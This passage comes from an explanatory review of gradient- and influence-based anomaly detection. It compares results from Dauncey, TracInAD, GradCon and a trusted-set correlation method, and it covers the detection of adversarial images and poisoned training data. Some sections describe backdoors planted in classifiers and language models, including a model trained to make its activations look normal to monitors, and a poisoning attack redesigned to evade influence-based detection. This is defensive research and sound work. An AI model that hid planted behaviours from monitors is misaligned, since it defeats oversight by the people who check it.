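| ImageNet32 | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.535 | 0.501 |

With the flow, gradients beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. When the flow was trained on CelebA and the foreign images came from CIFAR-10, for example, the AUROC was 0.946 for gradients and 0.773 for typicality. With the diffusion model, each method did better on ten pairs. Gradients did especially badly when the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the foreign images came from SVHN, where the AUROC was 0.557 for gradients and 0.901 for typicality. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that gradients work better with the flow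 because it has 1,353 layers and the diffusion model has only 276.

With models trained on ImageNet32, the method scored below chance on CelebA faces. Its AUROC was 0.300 with the flow and 0.357 with the diffusion model, so it usually scored faces as more normal than ImageNet32's own images. It also scored below chance on CIFAR-10, at 0.438 and 0.471. Dauncey and colleagues argue that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32. That is fair for two collections of everyday photographs, but the same argument is less convincing for CelebA, which consists entirely of faces. Typicality did even worse on all four of these comparisons.

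How the method combines the layers also matters. Replacing the last step with Fisher's method lowered the flow's average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.790. For the flow trained on ImageNet32 and tested on traffic signs, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.448. Both versions use the same gradients, so the 0.997 depends as much on how the method combines them as on the gradients themselves.

VAEs gave the weakest results, with single-image AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67. Dauncey and colleagues blame the models, which generated images with roughly the right colours but little recognisable content. The table compares gradient-based scores from the three papers for models trained on CIFAR-10. The papers used different networks and may have resized the faces differently, so the table can't show which score is best.

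| Score | Results from | Model | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient norm | Bergamin and colleagues | Glow | 0.784 | 0.582 |
| Score statistic, diagonal F | Bergamin and colleagues | Glow | 0.766 | 0.585 |
| ROSE | Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.940 | 0.694 |
| Layer-wise gradients | Dauncey and colleagues | Glow | 0.875 | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient norm | Bergamin and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.807 | 0.521 |
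| Score statistic, diagonal F | Bergamin and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.734 | 0.671 |
| ROSE | Choi and colleagues | VAE | 0.907 | 0.778 |
| Layer-wise gradients | Dauncey and colleagues | VAE | 0.590 | 0.469 |
| Layer-wise gradients | Dauncey and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.557 | 0.566 |

ROSE has the highest figures for both kinds of model, possibly because it approximates F better. But Dauncey and colleagues didn't run ROSE on their own models, and they don't claim to have beaten it. All the scores separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN better than from CelebA, except the diffusion model's, which are close to chance on both.

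### Judging several inputs at once

Gradients are much more useful when a detector can judge a batch of inputs from the same source. The gradients of normal inputs point in different directions and partly cancel when added, but those of foreign inputs may all point in the same direction.

Bergamin and colleagues give an example in which typicality can't help. A model has learned a normal distribution centred on zero, and the foreign inputs come from the same distribution with every negative value made positive. This change doesn't affect an input's distance from the centre, so neither its likelihood nor the size of its gradient is unusual. But for two inputs taken together, the score statistic for the means is the squared length of their sum. With 3,072 values per input, this averages about 10,060 for two foreign inputs and 6,144 for two ordinary ones, a difference of about 25 standard deviations.

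In Dauncey and colleagues' experiments, the flow's average AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.969 with batches of five images. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on faces, it rose from 0.516 to 0.953, while typicality stayed below chance at 0.474. Testing in batches would suit someone checking whether a camera or data supplier has changed. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a model's output on a single image, where no batch from the same source is available.

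## Does weak influence from known data reveal an anomalous input?

Weak influence from normal training data is an unreliable sign of an anomaly. Influence averaged over the training data mostly measures how far an input's loss fell during training, and the loss can fall further for an outlier than for a normal input. Comparing gradient directions or checking whether two losses vary together works better, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from classifiers.

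### The average influence of normal data

*TracInAD* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2022) builds on Kong and Chaudhuri's finding that unusual training examples tend to have high self-influence. It proposes that anomalies should also differ in how other examples influence them. If a model was trained only on normal data, most training examples should be proponents of a new normal input, because they come from the same distribution. Most should be opponents or weak proponents of an anomaly.

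The score for an input z is therefore its average TracIn influence from m random training examples:

TracInAD(z) = (1/m) Σₓ Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(x) · gᵢ(z).

By this reasoning, a low score marks an anomaly. The method draws a new random sample of training examples at each checkpoint i.

Thimonier and colleagues trained VAEs on four tabular datasets. Arrhythmia and Thyroid contain medical records, and the anomalies are rare heart conditions and overactive thyroids, respectively. KDD and KDDRev contain simulated network traffic. The anomalies in KDDRev are attacks, while in KDD the model trains on attacks and has to flag ordinary traffic.

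The table gives F1 scores, with standard deviations over repeated runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flagged inputs that are anomalies and the percentage of anomalies that the detector flags. The third column gives the score of a detector that flags every input.

| Dataset | Anomalies in the test data | Flagging everything | TracInAD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 25.5% | 40.6 | 54.6 ± 2.1 | 61.8 ± 1.8 |
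| Thyroid | 4.8% | 9.2 | 77.6 ± 5.4 | 76.8 ± 1.2 |
| KDD | 32.9% | 49.5 | 82.1 ± 0.6 | 99.4 ± 0.1 |
| KDDRev | 33.3% | 50.0 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 99.2 ± 0.3 |

TracInAD has the highest average on Thyroid, but its lead of 0.8 is well within the noise, because a standard deviation of 5.4 over ten runs gives a standard error of about 1.7. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) reported 77.0 ± 0.6 on Thyroid for a different detector, which is a similar score with much less variation. On KDD, TracInAD is far behind the best competing method and slightly behind local outlier factor (83.8), a classical method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

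Thimonier and colleagues don't report how well reconstruction error, a standard anomaly score for VAEs, did in the same VAEs. That would be the most useful comparison, because without it nobody can tell whether influence added anything. They do list results for an autoencoder from earlier work, but that was a different network. They also leave out FB-AE, an autoencoder method tested in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* (2020), the source of several of the rival scores. On Arrhythmia, FB-AE roughly matched that paper's own method, which scored 52.0, not far below TracInAD.

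Thimonier and colleagues did compare TracInAD with a model's usual anomaly score for Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed point. The usual score is an input's distance from that point. On Thyroid, this score had an average F1 of 40.1 over 200 runs, and TracInAD applied to the same kind of network had 50.1. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are far below the VAE's 77.6, and the results again varied a lot between runs. They suspect that TracInAD does better than the usual score when the underlying model is good and worse when it is poor.

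### What the average measures

The TracInAD formula explains why the method can fail. The analysis here is not from Thimonier and colleagues' paper. Suppose we average over all the training data instead of a random sample, and write ḡᵢ for the average training gradient at checkpoint i. The score becomes

Σᵢ ηᵢ ḡᵢ · gᵢ(z).

At a minimum of the training loss, ḡᵢ is zero, so every input gets a score of zero, however strange it is. Any information in the score comes from earlier in training. As with TracIn in general, the terms summed over every training step approximately equal the total fall in the loss on z.

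An outlier's loss can fall a lot because it starts high. With the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, three steps from θ = 0 at a learning rate of 0.5 move θ to 2, 3 and then 3.5.

| Input | Loss before training | Loss after training | Fall in loss | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 136.1 | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| −20 | 200 | 276.1 | −76.1 | −73.5 |

The score flags −20 as anomalous but makes 20 look far more normal than 2, which is a training example. The final loss, by contrast, is much higher for both outliers than for the normal input.

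In this run the score is 3.5 × (z − 1), so it rises with z. The starting point determines which outliers the score misses. If training starts at θ = 8 instead, the parameter moves down towards 4, and the score becomes 3.5 × (7 − z). The score then flags 20 and misses −20. Averaging the two runs doesn't help, because every input then scores 10.5.

Weak average influence doesn't reveal an anomalous input even when influence is computed by exact retraining. The leave-one-out influences on z = 2 were +2.5, +1.56, +0.72 and −2, which average 0.69. The influences on z = 20 were much larger in magnitude, but the positive and negative values cancel, so they also average 0.69, as they do for every other input.

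The problem is different in a model without a shared parameter, because an isolated input may depend very heavily on whichever training example is nearest. In the kernel density estimator, which puts a bell curve on every training example, the average influence is only 0.02 on z = 2 but about 23 on z = 20. Almost all the density at 20 comes from the curve on the training example at 10, so removing that example would raise the loss on 20 enormously.

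These are toy models, and TracInAD does much better than chance on real data. The analysis suggests this should happen when all inputs start with about the same loss, because a smaller fall then means a higher final loss and the score ranks inputs much as reconstruction error would. If starting losses differ, the score mixes starting loss with final loss. The Deep SVDD result suggests that the starting loss sometimes helps. The large gap between KDD and KDDRev, where normal and anomalous traffic swap roles, resembles the way the toy score catches outliers on only one side, but the learning rates in those two experiments also differed by a factor of 100.

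The paper's models may not have been near a minimum. For Arrhythmia, 20 passes over 193 training records in batches of 32 give about 140 updates, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Closer to a minimum, randomly sampling the training examples would become a problem because the true average gradient is close to zero, so the sampled average is mostly noise. Multiplying that noise by the input's own gradient produces errors that are random in sign and largest for the most unusual inputs. This may be one source of TracInAD's high variance.

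A simple test would be to compute the difference between the untrained and trained models' losses on each input, which takes two evaluations per input and no gradients. If this matched TracInAD, there would be no reason to compute influence. In slides for the paper, Thimonier and colleagues raise two other open questions: whether the maximum influence would work better than the mean, and how much anomalies in the training data would affect the score.

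### The direction of an input's gradient

The average influence depends on the length and direction of the input's gradient. Dividing it by the lengths of the input's gradient and the average training gradient leaves the cosine of the angle between them. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) uses this cosine as an anomaly score for VAEs and for plain autoencoders, which have no distribution over codes.

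They don't expect normal gradients to line up on their own, so they train the model to align them. At each step, they compute the cosine between the current gradient and the average of all earlier training gradients, separately for each decoder layer. They then average the cosines across layers, multiply by 0.03, and subtract the result from the training loss. Because the reference direction is an average over the whole run, it doesn't vanish when training converges. A low cosine for a new input marks it as an anomaly.

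Kwon and colleagues' theoretical argument conflicts with the one behind TracInAD. They use the Fisher kernel, g(x)ᵀF⁻¹g(z), which is the influence-function formula without the factor 1/n and with the Fisher information matrix F in place of the Hessian. They argue that it should ideally be larger between training data and anomalies than between training data and normal inputs, whereas Thimonier and colleagues expect influence on anomalies to be lower. In the toy models, either can happen. The Fisher kernel also doesn't directly support Kwon and colleagues' score, because the cosine removes the gradient's length and leaves out F.

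Kwon and colleagues trained each model on one class of CIFAR-10 and treated images from the other nine as anomalies. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten classes. The code penalty is the part of a VAE's loss that keeps its codes close to a standard normal distribution.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Code penalty | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.564 | – | – |
| Autoencoder trained for alignment | 0.554 | – | 0.661 |
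| VAE | 0.526 | 0.583 | – |
| VAE trained for alignment | 0.528 | 0.550 | 0.647 |

TracInAD lacks this comparison. In the same VAE, gradient direction has an AUROC 0.119 higher than reconstruction error and 0.097 higher than the code penalty. It also does better than the code penalty of a VAE trained without the constraint. Its AUROC of 0.647 is still low, although telling one class of small photographs from nine others is hard.

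Much of gradient direction's gain over reconstruction error comes from cases where reconstruction error fails badly. In the plain autoencoders, cars, trucks and frogs account for about four-fifths of the improvement, and reconstruction error was worse than chance for all three. For birds, cats and dogs, gradient direction did slightly worse than reconstruction error. On photographs of traffic signs, where the anomalies were the same signs under bad conditions, gradient direction's AUROC was 0.612 higher in rain. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, reconstruction error must have scored below 0.39 there.

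Kwon and colleagues' final method, GradCon, uses a plain autoencoder and adds the reconstruction error to the gradient score. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.664, compared with 0.657 for the best rival and 0.610 for a kernel density estimator. On handwritten digits it was 0.973, compared with 0.975 for the best rivals. GradCon uses about 231,000 parameters, while three of the more complex methods use 27 to 59 times as many.

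The main limitation is that the method requires training the model with the constraint. Kwon and colleagues don't report how well gradient direction works in a model trained without it, so these results are weak evidence that the score would work on an existing VAE.

Related methods for classifiers do use finished models. *GradOrth* (2023) finds the directions that matter most for the training data in a network's last layer, projects the new input's gradient onto them, and flags the input if the projection is small. This should work because gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along combinations of the inputs that the layer received in training. An input whose gradient points elsewhere would change the weights in a way the training data never did. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reduces the whole gradient to its main components and passes them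 to existing detectors, arguing that earlier work relied too much on gradient norms. Neither paper tests generative models.

### Comparing an input with a trusted set

Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. They look for unusual processing inside the model, which is not quite the same as looking for unusual inputs. Their method builds on the Bayesian influence function, which measures whether two losses rise and fall together across parameter settings near the trained ones. It has four steps:

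1. Draw parameter settings near the trained ones, usually 1,000 or 2,000 of them.
2. At each setting, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The true answer for a new input is unknown, so the method uses the model's own original answer as the label.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Combine the correlations, for example by averaging them. A low result marks an anomaly.

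The third step uses correlation because raw covariance, the usual influence estimate, gave misleading results. Losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more as the parameters change, which can make their covariance with trusted examples large. So weak correlation indicates an anomaly here, even when the influence is strong.

If the four numbers serve as the trusted set, the average covariance is 1/32 for every input, for the same reason that average influence was the same for every input. Correlation gives the 10 no more weight than the 1, 2 or 3, so their contributions no longer cancel exactly. The average correlation is 0.50 for the input 2, −0.48 for 20 and 0.48 for −20. The score now flags 20 but misses −20, because with only one parameter an input can pull in only two directions, far fewer than in a network.

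Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that unusual mechanisms should occupy directions in which the loss on trusted data is nearly flat, because a hidden behaviour that used the steep directions would noticeably disturb the model's ordinary answers. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters and a planted behaviour. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 steepest directions for normal inputs and the 1,605 steepest for inputs that triggered the planted behaviour. The argument applies less clearly to an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object, since nothing about it has to stay hidden.

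The main experiments test whether the method detects planted behaviours, which appear only on certain inputs. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a rating from 0 to 1 that rises when a defence stops the behaviour and falls when it loses accuracy on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of dataset and planted behaviour, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. Another version, which also uses the correlations among the test inputs, scored 0.97. The researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which a real user couldn't know in advance. One version, plain averaging, scored 0.784 on the hardest dataset, below the existing defence's 0.863.

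For language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, averaging the correlations gave AUROCs above 0.98 in all eight settings. The best of four detectors based on the models' internal activations scored between 0.761 and 0.976. On a model that had learned to make its activations look normal, the correlation method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910. These figures count only inputs on which the model behaved as its designers intended.

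The results for out-of-distribution images are more modest. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, and changed the method to track all the classifier's predicted probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for "near" datasets, which resemble the training data, and "far" datasets, which are more different.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
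|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Trusted set, all inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours among features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest predicted probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

When the method scores inputs one at a time, it does worse than nearest neighbours in every column. It also does worse than the classifier's own confidence in three of the four, although confidence takes only one pass through the network. The second version does best on the far datasets, but it needs all the test inputs at once. As with the batches in the previous section, a group of out-of-distribution inputs is easier to detect than a single one.

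In one experiment, a language model judges whether sums are correct in the manner of one of two characters. Alice judges correctly, while Bob follows a false rule. With only Alice's answers in the trusted set, the version of the method that uses all inputs together separated Bob's answers perfectly. A test for unfamiliar text would probably miss the difference, because both characters answer "True" or "False" to the same kind of sum and little differs except the name and the reasoning behind the answer. However, a foreign input that the model processes in the usual way could correlate well with the trusted set and pass as normal, which matters for OOD detection.

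The trusted set doesn't have to be large or perfectly clean. For one image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the behaviour the detector was meant to find, the AUROC for three versions of the method fell from 0.968–0.997 to 0.878–0.931. Computation time is a larger obstacle. On one H100 GPU, the method takes about 12 seconds per input for the smaller language model and 26 for the larger one, while the activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds for the smaller one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower method only on the inputs it flags.

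### Adversarial inputs and tampered training data

Attackers create some anomalous inputs, such as adversarial images, which are ordinary images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The version of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method that takes all inputs together detected adversarial images from four attacks with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, combined influence with similarity. For an ordinary image, the training images that an influence function ranks as most helpful are usually also its nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer. For an adversarial image, the two groups often differ, because the attack moves the image's features away from those of the training images that most support the prediction.

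Their detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images for an input, measures how far they are from it and where they rank among its neighbours, and gives these numbers to a simple classifier. Across six attacks, its AUROC was 0.951 or higher on CIFAR-10, but ranged from 0.749 to almost 1 on CIFAR-100. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the distances to the most helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 0.998. A detector that used only nearest neighbours and their labels scored 0.958 on the same attack, so influence seems to have improved detection.

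The classifier in this detector needs adversarial images to train on. When Cohen and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on five others, the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.870 to 0.990. The detector is also slow, because each new image requires influence scores for the training set. In their tests, they computed scores for only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

Attackers can also tamper with the training data so that a model later mislabels particular inputs. These inputs are marked by strong rather than weak influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, point out that when an attacker can add only a few examples, each must strongly influence the targeted input. Most other inputs have many weak influences and few strong ones.

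The method calculates the influence of every training example on an input, subtracts the median, and divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. It then checks how large the highest values are. Using the tenth-highest value instead of the highest, for example, prevents one odd training example from causing a false alarm, but makes attacks with fewer than ten examples hard to detect.

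Ordinary influence estimates weren't good enough for this, because a model can fit a group of similar examples so closely that the loss and gradient for each become tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as airplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks then classified every new zero as an airplane, yet influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as most influential for that answer. With gradients scaled to equal length at every TracIn checkpoint, the added zeros consistently ranked first.

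With that change, the method identified the targeted inputs almost perfectly for three of four attacks on image, speech and text classifiers. For the fourth, it ranked the target first about three-quarters of the time. When Hammoudeh and Lowd redesigned the fourth attack to keep its influence low, the detection score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. TracInAD would probably miss such targets, because a group of strong proponents raises an input's average influence and makes it look more normal.
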